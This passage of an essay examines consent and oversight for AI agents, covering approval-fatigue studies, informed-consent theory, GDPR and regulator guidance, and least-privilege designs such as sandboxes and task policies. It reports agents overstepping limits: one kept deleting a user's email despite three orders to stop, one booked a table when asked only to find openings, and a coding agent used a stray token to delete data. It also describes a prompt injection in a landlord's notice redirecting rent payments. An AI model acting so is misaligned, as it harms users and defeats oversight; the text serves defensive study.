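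In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

Developers describe their supervision in much the same way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the data-sharing study, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

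Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. Among less careful reviewers, 67% did so, a difference small enough to be chance. The careful reviewers check the code more closely than what the agent does while writing it. They will have to answer for the code, but a command can expose a password without leaving any trace there.

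Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more, though the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code, however, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

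In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This roughly fits Herley's argument, since it saves effort for the requests that could do the most harm.

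The 1,053 testers show why this may fail in practice. A user has to notice that a request is dangerous before giving it more attention, and someone who approves by reflex may not notice. Both surveys also rely on self-reports, and few people know how often they have failed to notice something.

### Lapses that people don't notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between feeling careful and being careful. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Some had done so on purpose, because the task was unimportant or they were short of time. One called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked properly. One interviewee started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

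Given these accounts, "stopped caring" is too simple an explanation. Someone can choose to skip the check on a trivial task, and that may be a good decision. But people can also stop checking without deciding to. If they believe they are still checking, they will think a reminder to be careful is meant for other people.

The researchers then gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants failed to fix it in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who knew the programming language well did better than the rest, but frequent agent users did not.

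A visible failure seemed to restore attention, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, but the difference remained when the researchers allowed for this. Participants were reviewing finished code, so the result applies to permission prompts only if people's checking lapses in the same way there. If it does, people have very little reason to stay alert when an agent works well most of the time.

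Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that handing work to an agent weakens a person's judgment as well as her attention. She gets less practice at the work and knows less about its current state, so she becomes worse at judging when to step in. They draw on decades of automation research, which found that operators of reliable machines were often unprepared when the machines failed. Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, and they argue for their position without testing it. Still, they raise a serious problem for anyone who hopes that people can watch agents instead of approving their actions. The experienced users who interrupt more often may be relying on knowledge they gained when they wrote the code themselves.

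Watching an agent also works only if the user has time to act. A user who sees an agent rewriting a report badly can stop it and lose only a minute's work, but she can't stop a payment that has already gone through. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email while she told it three times to stop.

### When more prompts make an agent less safe

Asking a person to review more actions can let more dangerous ones through if the person's attention runs out. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires, software scores each action for risk and sends everything above a threshold to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends her so many actions that she may be too tired to catch the dangerous ones. The safest threshold is somewhere in between.

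A reviewer who can answer 50 requests before tiring does best when she sees 72% of the agent's actions. At that rate, 22% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% when she sees every action. A reviewer who tires after 10 requests does best when she sees 64% of the actions, but more than half of the dangerous ones still get through.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she starts to tire. Turan acknowledges that this is optimistic.
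- Every request tires her equally, whether it is a trivial command or a difficult judgement.
- She never recovers, because the model counts all the requests so far and includes no breaks.
- The software can tell risky actions from safe ones at least roughly. If its scores were random, sending more actions would always catch more of the dangerous ones, because even an exhausted reviewer in the model catches one in five.
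- There is a correct answer about which actions are dangerous. Turan labelled all 125 alone. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one considered 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

The first assumption looks very generous compared with how Anthropic's testers performed. Early in a session, they caught about 17% of dangerous commands, a smaller share than Turan's reviewer catches when she is completely exhausted.

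With the testers' figures, cutting the number of prompts helps much less than it does in the model. Suppose an agent asks to run 100 commands, and a user's chance of blocking a dangerous one falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays there. If she sees all 100 commands, she blocks about 8% of the dangerous ones. If software shows her only the ten that look riskiest, and these include half of the dangerous ones, she again blocks about 8%. This saves her 90 prompts without making her less safe. But even if those ten prompts included every dangerous command, she would block only about 16% of them.

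## What would make consent to an agent meaningful

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but it would be odd to say they consented to them. Pressing a button is weak evidence of consent if the person didn't know what the button would do or had no real way to refuse. Consent is meaningful when it is informed, specific, free and revocable enough to count as the person's own decision.

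### The conditions of valid consent

Philosophers and lawyers worked out most of these conditions for medicine and research. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of consent. In the first, a person intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without anyone else controlling her decision. In the second, she satisfies an institution's rules, for example by signing a hospital's form, whether or not she understood it. A consent screen reliably produces only the second kind of consent.

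The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The person must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. These requirements are a good checklist for the lecturer's conference trip, although they apply to the use of personal data, not to spending money or deleting files. Companies can also often use personal data on other legal grounds, such as a contract with the user.

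Her consent would be informed only if she knew who gets access, to what, and for how long. The mail service's screen listed reading, sending and deleting mail, but not where the developer sends the text of her messages or how long the developer keeps it.

She would also have to understand what she read, which phone users often didn't. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial but not complete understanding. The lecturer can consent without knowing what a refresh token is, as long as she knows that the agent can write to her dean in her name.

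Her choice to use an agent looks free because nobody forced her. It would be less free if her university had closed its travel office and the agent wouldn't start without permission to delete mail.

Specific consent is consent for a stated purpose. She wanted someone to arrange a trip, but the grant covers her whole mailbox and names no purpose. Describing the purpose as "using an AI agent" would not make the consent specific. The use of an agent "is not a purpose in itself", according to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD.

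Finally, she can disconnect the mailbox, which stops the agent from reading new mail but can't undo what it has already read or sent. Disconnecting also has to work. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026) mentions someone testing Instinct, a personal assistant, who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account.

The same person can meet these conditions at one point in a task but not at another. When the lecturer approves the $340 fare, she knows the price, the purpose and the result, and she can easily refuse. When she connects her mailbox, she probably understands much less about what she is agreeing to, even though that permission covers much more.

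### Acts that nobody can foresee

There is also an argument that a broad grant can't amount to consent to what the agent later does, however carefully the user reads the screen:

1. To consent to an act, a person must have some idea of what the act is.
2. An agent works out its actions while it runs, so nobody can list them when the user grants access.
3. The user therefore has no idea of many of the acts that her grant will allow.
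4. By granting access, she does not consent to those acts.

The second premise is hard to deny, because Wu and colleagues' observation about agents applies to developers as much as to users. The argument's weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. A person can know what kind of acts she is agreeing to without being able to list them. A client lets a lawyer negotiate a lease without knowing what letters the lawyer will write, and an executive lets an assistant handle routine mail that hasn't arrived yet. Both have validly authorised acts they could not foresee, because they agreed to a purpose and to limits.

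On this view, the lecturer consents to whatever falls within a description she understood, such as "arrange my trip for up to $600". If the agent emails the organisers to ask whether the hotel serves breakfast, she has consented to that, although she never thought about breakfast. If it books a $590 flight with two changes, she has probably consented to that too, even if she hates it, because delegating a choice means accepting some bad ones.

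A harder case is an agent that is asked to book a flight and declines a dinner invitation that clashes with it. Declining does help with the trip, in a sense, but few people would think that asking for a flight includes managing their friendships. A search through ten years of the user's mail to learn which airlines she likes is harder still. The search clearly serves the purpose of booking the flight, so only a limit on what the agent may read could exclude it.

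Vogel cites a case that Forbes first reported. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. His access settings evidently allowed a booking, but he had no reason to expect one because he had only asked it to find openings.

The reply about lawyers therefore defeats the general argument, but it doesn't show that the lecturer meaningfully consented to everything her grant allows. A client gives her lawyer authority for a stated purpose. The mail service receives only a list of scopes, without the lecturer's unstated purpose or the limits she set in the chat, so the grant permits more than she consented to. If the agent turns down her friend's invitation, the developer can't fairly answer that she agreed to it when she pressed "Allow".

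The GDPR's preamble makes an exception for scientific research, because researchers often can't say in advance how they will use people's data. It allows people to consent to a whole area of research, provided that the researchers keep to recognised ethical standards. These standards make up for what participants couldn't know when they consented. Someone who delegates a task to another person relies on similar protections.

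### What human delegation relies on

A client can trust a lawyer with vague instructions partly because the lawyer must put her interests first and can lose the right to practise. Under American agency law, which governs people who act for others, a representative's authority depends on what he reasonably believes the client wants. But American bar rules leave the decision to settle a case to the client, however much she trusts her lawyer.

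| | A lawyer or human assistant | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Often has a legal duty to serve the client's interests | Has no duties, and its developer may have other interests |
| Liability | The client can sue or dismiss them | The user can only pursue the people and companies behind it |
| Shared norms | Usually knows what a request leaves unsaid | Often acts as if it knows, but not dependably |
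| Enforced limits | Can usually overspend on a card they hold | Software can block any payment above $600 |

AEPD considers a case much like the lecturer's, in which an agent replaces the administrator who arranged an organisation's travel. AEPD concludes that if the agent consults the same services as the administrator did, the data processing is the same and needs no new legal ground. This seems right about where the data goes. But the administrator also had a contract, a reputation and a sense of what she shouldn't look into, and the organisation has to replace those too.

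Loyalty is probably the largest gap. A shopping agent's developer might earn money from shops, and those shops would benefit from an agent that knows what its user can afford. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers use data about a customer to decide what to charge her. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, US Senator Mark Warner wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who have a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. A program can't owe a legal duty, so the duty would have to bind the companies that make or run the agent.

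Those companies can also be liable when an agent causes harm. Vogel notes that California no longer lets a company escape civil liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. But this doesn't settle who pays. If the lecturer's agent books the wrong city, she, the developer and the booking site could still blame one another.

Agents follow shared norms better than one might expect of software. The newest models in Kanchi's experiments left other agents' work alone even when they would have gained by interfering. But the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested overstepped in awkward situations so often that a human assistant who did the same would soon lose their job.

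Agents have one advantage over human assistants, which is that software can make it impossible for them to overspend. An assistant with a company card can still spend too much. A user who can't rely on an agent's loyalty can therefore rely on limits, provided someone has set them. The lecturer gave the agent access to a whole mailbox and a saved card, so it has as much freedom as a human assistant but lacks an assistant's reasons to use that freedom well.

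### How the layout of a choice changes the answer

Consent also has to be free, and the best evidence on this comes from cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the banner on a German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors were most likely to respond when the banner was in the lower left of the window. Their answers depended heavily on whether the boxes were already ticked. Roughly 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when they were, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when the boxes started out empty.

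The visitors in each group presumably had similar views about tracking, so the pre-ticked boxes must have produced nearly all of the acceptances. Many people just want the banner to go away and choose whichever answer is quickest, so the result doesn't show that more than 99.9% had considered tracking and objected to it. The default largely determines these people's answer, which is a reason to choose one that does little harm if nobody thinks about it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent.

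Midas Nouwens and colleagues looked at buttons in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). They examined 680 of the most popular websites in Britain, all of which used one of the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% met the minimal requirements that the researchers derived from European law, and about half had no button to reject everything. The researchers then tested eight common designs in a field experiment with 40 people:

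- Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.
- Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.
- It made no difference whether the notice was a banner or blocked the page until the person answered.

Forty people is a small sample, though each of them answered many notices. Moving the refuse button to a second page changed more than one answer in five, even though people could still refuse there. An agent's connection screen could easily have the same flaw if it shows a large "Allow" button and puts the individual permissions behind a link. The size of the effect may differ, because the lecturer wants her trip, whereas tracking gives website visitors nothing they want.

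A refusal also has to take effect. Woollaston (2026) reports in *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* that in Europe, 56% of websites kept tracking people who had rejected cookies, up from 52% before Google removed a privacy setting in June 2026. The figures come from Privado, a privacy company whose business benefits from such findings. If they are roughly right, rejecting cookies made little difference for many people.

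### When an agent works only with full access

Suppose an AI travel agent won't start unless the lecturer gives it access to her entire mailbox, including permission to delete messages. Faden and Beauchamp define coercion as a credible threat of harm that a person can't reasonably be expected to resist. By that definition, the developer isn't coercing her, because it makes no threat and she can still book the trip herself, as she did last year.

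European law requires more for valid consent than the absence of threats. Under the GDPR, consent is suspect if a company makes a service depend on data use that the service doesn't need. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that users must be able to refuse such uses without giving up the whole service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee, if necessary, for an equivalent version.

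It follows, as a rough test, that a user is free to refuse access if she loses only the features that need it. If she also loses features that don't need it, someone is using them to pressure her into granting the access. An agent that sorts a whole mailbox can reasonably require permission to read all of it, but a travel-booking agent can't reasonably require permission to delete the mailbox.

The test gives an awkward result for services such as Gmail, where even a scrupulous developer must ask to read everything. The developer has done nothing wrong, but the lecturer is under the same pressure as before. Only the mail service can relieve that pressure, and a better-worded consent screen wouldn't help.

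Refusal can also become harder over time. An employee whose manager expects her to use an agent risks more than inconvenience by refusing, and the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power. People could face similar pressure without a manager if conferences accepted bookings only from agents.

Developers might also offer a choice between free use with full access and paid use with narrow access. Websites already offer a similar choice about tracking, called "pay or consent". The European Data Protection Board plans to issue guidance on it as part of its work for 2026 and 2027, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The price would matter a great deal, because few people would call the choice voluntary if narrow access cost $200 a month.

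### Whether consent can do the job

Even if every screen were clear and fair, consent might still protect people badly. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues this in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Part of his case is that people don't read or understand what they agree to. The more interesting part concerns obstacles that would defeat even a careful and well-informed person:

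- There are too many organisations to deal with. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website she visited would take an American about 200 hours a year.
- Pieces of data that are harmless alone can reveal a great deal together, and nobody can predict the combinations when agreeing to share one of them.
- People have to weigh an immediate benefit against harm that may come years later, from a company they have never heard of.

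All of these apply to agents, and the second probably applies more strongly. The lecturer might not mind the agent seeing any one of her flight times, a pharmacy receipt or the name of a clinic in her calendar. But an agent that can read all three might infer an illness she has told nobody about. No prompt about the calendar could have warned her of this, because the inference also depends on what is in her mail.

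Solove concludes that consent can't be the justification for nearly everything companies do with people's data. The obvious alternative is for the law to forbid some uses even when people consent. He calls the problem a dilemma because he accepts that this alternative has a serious drawback. Taking away a choice because people make it badly is paternalistic. Such bans also hurt some people more than others. A careful user who wants an agent to pay her bills loses the option because other users are careless, and someone with a disability may lose help that she can't easily get elsewhere.

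The paternalism objection is strong against outright bans, such as a rule that no agent may ever make a payment. It is much weaker against a default spending limit, because the user can raise it. A rule that stops a user from exposing her colleagues' letters is not paternalistic, because it protects the colleagues. Many of the rules people might want for agents are of these milder kinds.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposes a middle course. The law would still accept imperfect consent, but only as a weak licence that regulators could question. Companies would still have to be loyal, respect people's reasonable expectations and avoid unreasonable risks. If the lecturer pressed "Allow", the agent could look through her mail for the trip, but the developer could not use her consent to defend everything the agent did there. These duties fit the comparison with lawyers well because they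 would supply some of the loyalty that the software lacks. However, courts would have to decide what people reasonably expect from products that are only a year or two old.

### What regulators advise

Regulators have begun to set out how consent and responsibility apply to agents. In Britain, they have mainly told companies that existing law still binds them. The competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators said this jointly on October 30, 2026, in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from DRCF, the forum through which they cooperate. DRCF (2026) also wrote to ministers in November about what the regulators expect of firms that launch personal agents. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the financial regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice for firms.

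The British data protection regulator, ICO, lists among the new risks that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks, and that agents may use more personal information than their instructions require. Companies remain responsible in either case. ICO's Richard Nevinson said, "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. On advertising, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) calls for automation to help pass people's choices, including withdrawals of consent, to every company involved. More detailed rules are still to come in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, for which ICO collected evidence about agents until November 20, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

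Spain's AEPD has published the most detailed advice on consent. Its February guidance covers organisations but not household use, so it would apply to an agent run by the lecturer's university but not to one she runs for herself. Where an organisation relies on consent, AEPD suggests letting people decide separately about categories of data, uses and recipients, and change their minds at any time. It also warns organisations against shifting all responsibility onto the user or the person supervising the agent.

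On October 27, AEPD followed this with ten recommendations for ordinary users, a date given by Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* tells people to grant access, not blank cheques, and adds that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not the same as being in control. Users should:

- connect one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, where the service allows it;
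- avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand how far it reaches;
- check the recipient, amount, date and attachment before approving an action, because a summary can hide what matters;
- require confirmation before an agent acts on the outside world if it both handles strangers' messages and has access to private information.

AEPD also tells users to write down what the agent must not do, but warns that these written limits can't replace permissions and confirmations. The lecturer's instruction, "Check with me before you book anything", is one such limit.

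This advice is sound, but following all of it would be a lot of work. Users would have to review their connections regularly, read every approval and check the privacy settings of each service, which is much the same workload that Solove thinks nobody can manage. AEPD warns users that they may be responsible for what they have allowed an agent to do, so those who fall behind could face the consequences. The guide also lists what providers should offer, including understandable permissions, a history of the agent's activity and an immediate way to stop it (summarised in Hennis, 2026, *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*). These measures would help even users who never read the guide.

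AEPD also reminds users that they can't consent for other people. The lecturer's mailbox holds messages from students about their health and from colleagues about their marriages. Her authorisation, AEPD writes, doesn't let her do whatever she likes with their information. Even if she understood the consent screen, agreed to it freely and disconnected the agent a week later, the students and colleagues would have had no say in the agent's access to their messages.

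## Giving an agent only the access its task needs

If the lecturer's agent could open only the organisers' thread, the students and colleagues who write to her would have much less to worry about. Narrow access would also protect the lecturer when she approves a request without reading it, because the agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

By the mid-1970s, computer scientists had settled on two principles for limiting access. Under least privilege, a program has only the access its task requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege. Under fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access and gets only what someone explicitly permits.

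The main argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If the lecturer lists what her agent may do and forgets the airline's website, the agent gets stuck and she soon finds out. If she lists only what it may not do, the agent can still do anything she forgot to list, and she may not find out until it does. At PocketOS, nobody had thought to keep the coding agent away from a token in an unrelated file.

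### What a narrow grant can limit

A grant can be broad or narrow in several ways, as the lecturer's trip shows.

| What the grant limits | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The whole mailbox | The organisers' thread |
| Operation | Read, send and delete | Read and reply |
| Recipient | Anyone | The organisers and the airline |
| Amount | The card's limit | $600 |
| Time | Until she withdraws it | Until the day after the conference |
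| Number of uses | Unlimited | One booking |

These limits work best together. A limit of $600 per payment does little if the agent can make ten payments, and even a $600 total could go to a stranger if the grant doesn't name the recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a system can limit how much of a tool's output the model receives and how much access an agent can pass to another agent that does part of the task.

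*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a system that can express many of these limits. An application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days. Each permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading or creating. The lecturer could let the agent read October 15 and 16 and nothing else, and her bank could let it see only her card's last five transactions. Before each call, the system works out which permissions the call requires and blocks it unless she has granted them all. If she asks the agent to find time for a meeting and it tries to delete another event to make room, the deletion fails.

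A narrow grant can still reveal information beyond what it covers. If one of the two days contains a meeting marked "weekly", the agent learns something about the other weeks too. Sharma and Grossman also rely on each application to label its data and operations correctly, which is extra work for its developers.

OAuth scopes can't express most of the limits in the table, and according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), finer scopes would not solve the problem. A scope names a type of operation, such as making a payment, while a task usually requires a particular one. If the organisers send an invoice for a workshop, the agent should be able to pay the amount on it, but the payment service can't know that amount when the lecturer connects her card.

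### Computing the smallest grant

Even with existing scopes, software can work out which ones a task requires. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that does this in several steps:

1. It takes from each service's public documentation a list of the scopes that allow each operation.
2. The agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to carry out.
3. A solver finds the set of scopes that covers the whole plan at the lowest total weight, where a higher weight means broader access.
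4. The system asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent doesn't already have.
5. It checks every call against the approved scopes. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent, so the agent can't go around the check.

The third step solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each scope s has a weight w(s) and a variable x(s), which is 1 if the system requests the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of w(s) × x(s), provided that each operation in the plan is covered by at least one requested scope.

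For the lecturer's trip, suppose that full mail access has a weight of 10, reading mail 4, sending mail 3, full calendar access 5 and reading the calendar 2. If the agent only has to read her mail and calendar, the lowest total weight is 4 + 2 = 6, compared with 15 for full access to both. If it also has to reply to the organisers, the lowest total is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Full mail access would also let it read and reply, but adding permission to read the calendar would bring the total to 12.

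The solver's choice depends on the weights. If full mail access weighed 6 instead of 10, the solver would choose it for the trip with a reply, since 6 + 2 is less than 9, and the agent could then delete the mailbox. Zhu and colleagues base a scope's weight on the number of operations it allows, which can also lead the solver to choose too broad a scope when narrow ones overlap. Suppose two narrow scopes allow 30 operations each, 20 of them the same. Together they allow 40 operations but weigh 60, so the solver would instead choose a broad scope that allows 50 operations and weighs 50. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute other weights.

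Some tasks have no single smallest sufficient grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. Here, one grant is smaller than another if it allows only part of what the other allows. For about 30% of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft's tables and 3.2% of those from Google's, at least two grants were each sufficient, neither was smaller than the other, and no grant smaller than either was sufficient.

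For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. The first allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, and the second allows 565, 61 of which change something. The first is better for limiting how much the agent can reach, and the second for limiting damage. A solver will pick one according to its weights, but Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That makes sense for a company's administrator, but a default that avoids irreversible actions would probably serve the lecturer better, since she has little chance of comparing 286 operations with 565.

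Computing the least access a task needs can also expose careless requests by developers. Zhu and colleagues compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude requested when users connected outside services with the scopes that their advertised features required. Six connections requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for instance, was advertised as only reading mail, but it requested access that also allowed changing and deleting it. That access allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The companies could have removed the excess access without removing any advertised features. These figures date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the connections since.

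Add-ons can also give an agent more access than it needs. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found that 6,590 (about 10%) were over-privileged.

### Letting the user's own action grant access

A user who attaches a photo to a message has already shown which photo she wants to share. If the system gives the app that photo and no other, it doesn't need to ask her anything. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea from picking files to cameras, location and other resources.

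In their design, an app that takes pictures includes a camera button that belongs to the operating system. Pressing it takes a picture and gives the app permission to do so at that moment. The operating system checks that a person pressed the button and that the app hasn't covered or disguised it. The button must also have been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't move it under the user's finger just as she taps something else.

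To see how many apps could work this way, the researchers examined 100 popular Android apps. Of the apps' 143 uses of sensitive resources, 62% required access only once or for one session, in direct response to something the user did. The researchers estimated that only five of the apps needed permanent access, although Android gave it to all of them. The design would also have prevented 36 of 44 known flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox that involved access to the user's resources.

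The approach matches what people expect. In a survey of 186 people, most thought an app could not use the camera or send text messages before they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to. They were less concerned about location. The sample was 83% male and mostly experienced with smartphones, so the exact shares may not apply to everyone.

The lecturer could use the same method by dragging the organisers' thread into her chat with the agent. This would grant access to 12 messages instead of 40,000, with no permission prompt for her to get used to. Google Drive's scope for files that the user picks already works much like this.

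Gestures are less useful when the agent has to search for something. If the lecturer has lost an invoice, she can't pick out the right message for the agent. The agent also keeps working after she walks away, and it may need to make decisions that none of her gestures covered. An app can also trick people into making a gesture. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the circles are buttons that share the player's location.

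### Writing a policy for each task

When the user can't point to everything the agent needs, a model can write a policy for the task before the agent starts. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the policy. Progent, for example, uses rules about which tools the agent can call and which arguments (details such as the recipient and amount of a payment) it can give them.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much unnecessary access such systems leave open. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a notice from her landlord and adjust her rent payment. The rent is rising from 1,100 to 1,200, so the agent has to change one standing order. An attacker has added text to the notice telling the agent to change a different standing order so that it pays the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only names permitted tools can't allow one and block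 the other.

Most tests of agent security record whether an attack succeeded, but an attack can fail because the agent ignored it, even if the policy would have let it through. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested each system with calls that the agent had never proposed, at many points in 97 tasks, and recorded which calls the system would have allowed. They counted an excess call more heavily if it could do more harm, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as a harmless read.

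The table shows results for Progent and AC4A, both using policies written by Claude Sonnet 5, and for three simple policies as a comparison.

| Policy | Excess access left open | Needed calls allowed | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100% | 100% | 609 of 609 |
| Allow the tools the task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 |
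| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 |
| Allow only the exact arguments in the answer key | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |

An attack that gets past the policy still fails if the agent ignores the attack. The test's own success checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest relied on the researchers' rules about what each task needed.

Limiting the tools removes almost two thirds of the excess, and Progent and AC4A remove most of the rest by limiting the arguments. But Progent and AC4A would both have let the agent set the rent to zero or one cent, as well as to 1,200.

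The difference in excess access between Progent and AC4A is too small to mean much, but the two systems affected the agent's work very differently. The agent completed 87.6% of the tasks both with and without Progent. With AC4A, completion fell from 85.6% to 50.5%. One of the people who tested AC4A also helped design it, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the drop.

AC4A did poorly mostly because of the policies the model wrote for it. It only enforces the permissions it is given. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the policies, completion fell further, to 39.2%. A person who knew the task well might have written better policies, but few people would want to write one every time they delegate a task.

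### Confining the agent in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits what every program inside it can reach. For a coding agent, the operating system might allow changes only in the project's folder and connections only to a short list of websites. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network.

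When an agent runs commands in a sandbox, the user doesn't have to judge each one. A script that tries to delete files outside the project, for example, will fail even if the user doesn't know what the script contains. So the software can run most commands without asking, and prompt the user only when a command needs access to something outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. With fewer prompts, people may also read each one more carefully and make better decisions, but the 84% figure doesn't measure that.

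The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. With unrestricted network access, the agent could be tricked by hostile text into uploading the project's passwords, and with unrestricted file access it could erase the user's photos. At PocketOS, the agent found the token in the code it was working on, so limiting the agent to the project folder would probably not have helped. If its work didn't require connections to the hosting company, blocking them would have stopped the deletion.

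Sandboxes are less useful for an agent that works mainly through online accounts. If a sandbox checks only the address an agent connects to, it can't let the lecturer's agent read her mail without also letting it delete messages. A sandbox also can't protect the contents of a folder the agent has to change. In the scenario where agents tidied a folder and destroyed the only copy of the company's credentials, the credentials were in that folder.

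### When a task's needs appear late

A common objection to narrow access is that nobody knows at the start what an open-ended task will require. The lecturer may ask for help with her trip and find out a week later that she needs a visa letter, so the agent has to search her old mail for the last one. If the system had fixed the agent's access on the first day, it would have had to include the whole mailbox to allow for needs like this one.

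The system can instead give the agent little access at first and add more when the agent needs it. In the design by Zhu and colleagues, the agent starts with none. Each time it needs another scope, the user can refuse or allow it once, until the session ends, or always.

An agent that gains access in small steps could end up with more than it would if the system planned for the whole task. Xu tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows, each using two to eight operations from one Google service. Choosing the narrowest available grant at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Even choosing the broadest of the minimal grants at each step led to excess access in only 5.5% of workflows. These results depend on how Google divides its scopes, and arranging a trip that involves mail, a calendar and payments might turn out differently.

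New information can also help the system remove access. Progent updates its policy as the agent learns more, so once the agent has read the landlord's notice, it can limit access to the right standing order. When Sharma and colleagues turned off these updates, the excess access left open rose from 10.3% to 16.0%, while the share of needed calls allowed hardly changed.

Asking step by step leads to more prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent with access to Gmail. Depending on how the simulated users answered, 18% to 60% of requests led to a prompt. A user played by a language model answered about a quarter as many prompts as it would have if the system had asked about each type of operation separately. Real users might choose "always" sooner to stop the prompts, and the agent would then keep the access.

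### Letting unused access expire

Access that suits a task today may be excessive next month. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and keeping access narrow for as long as it lasts. Suppose the trip takes 21 days to arrange and the lecturer forgets to disconnect her mailbox for a year. Even if she originally granted only the access the trip needed, the agent has unneeded access for 344 days, or 94% of the year.

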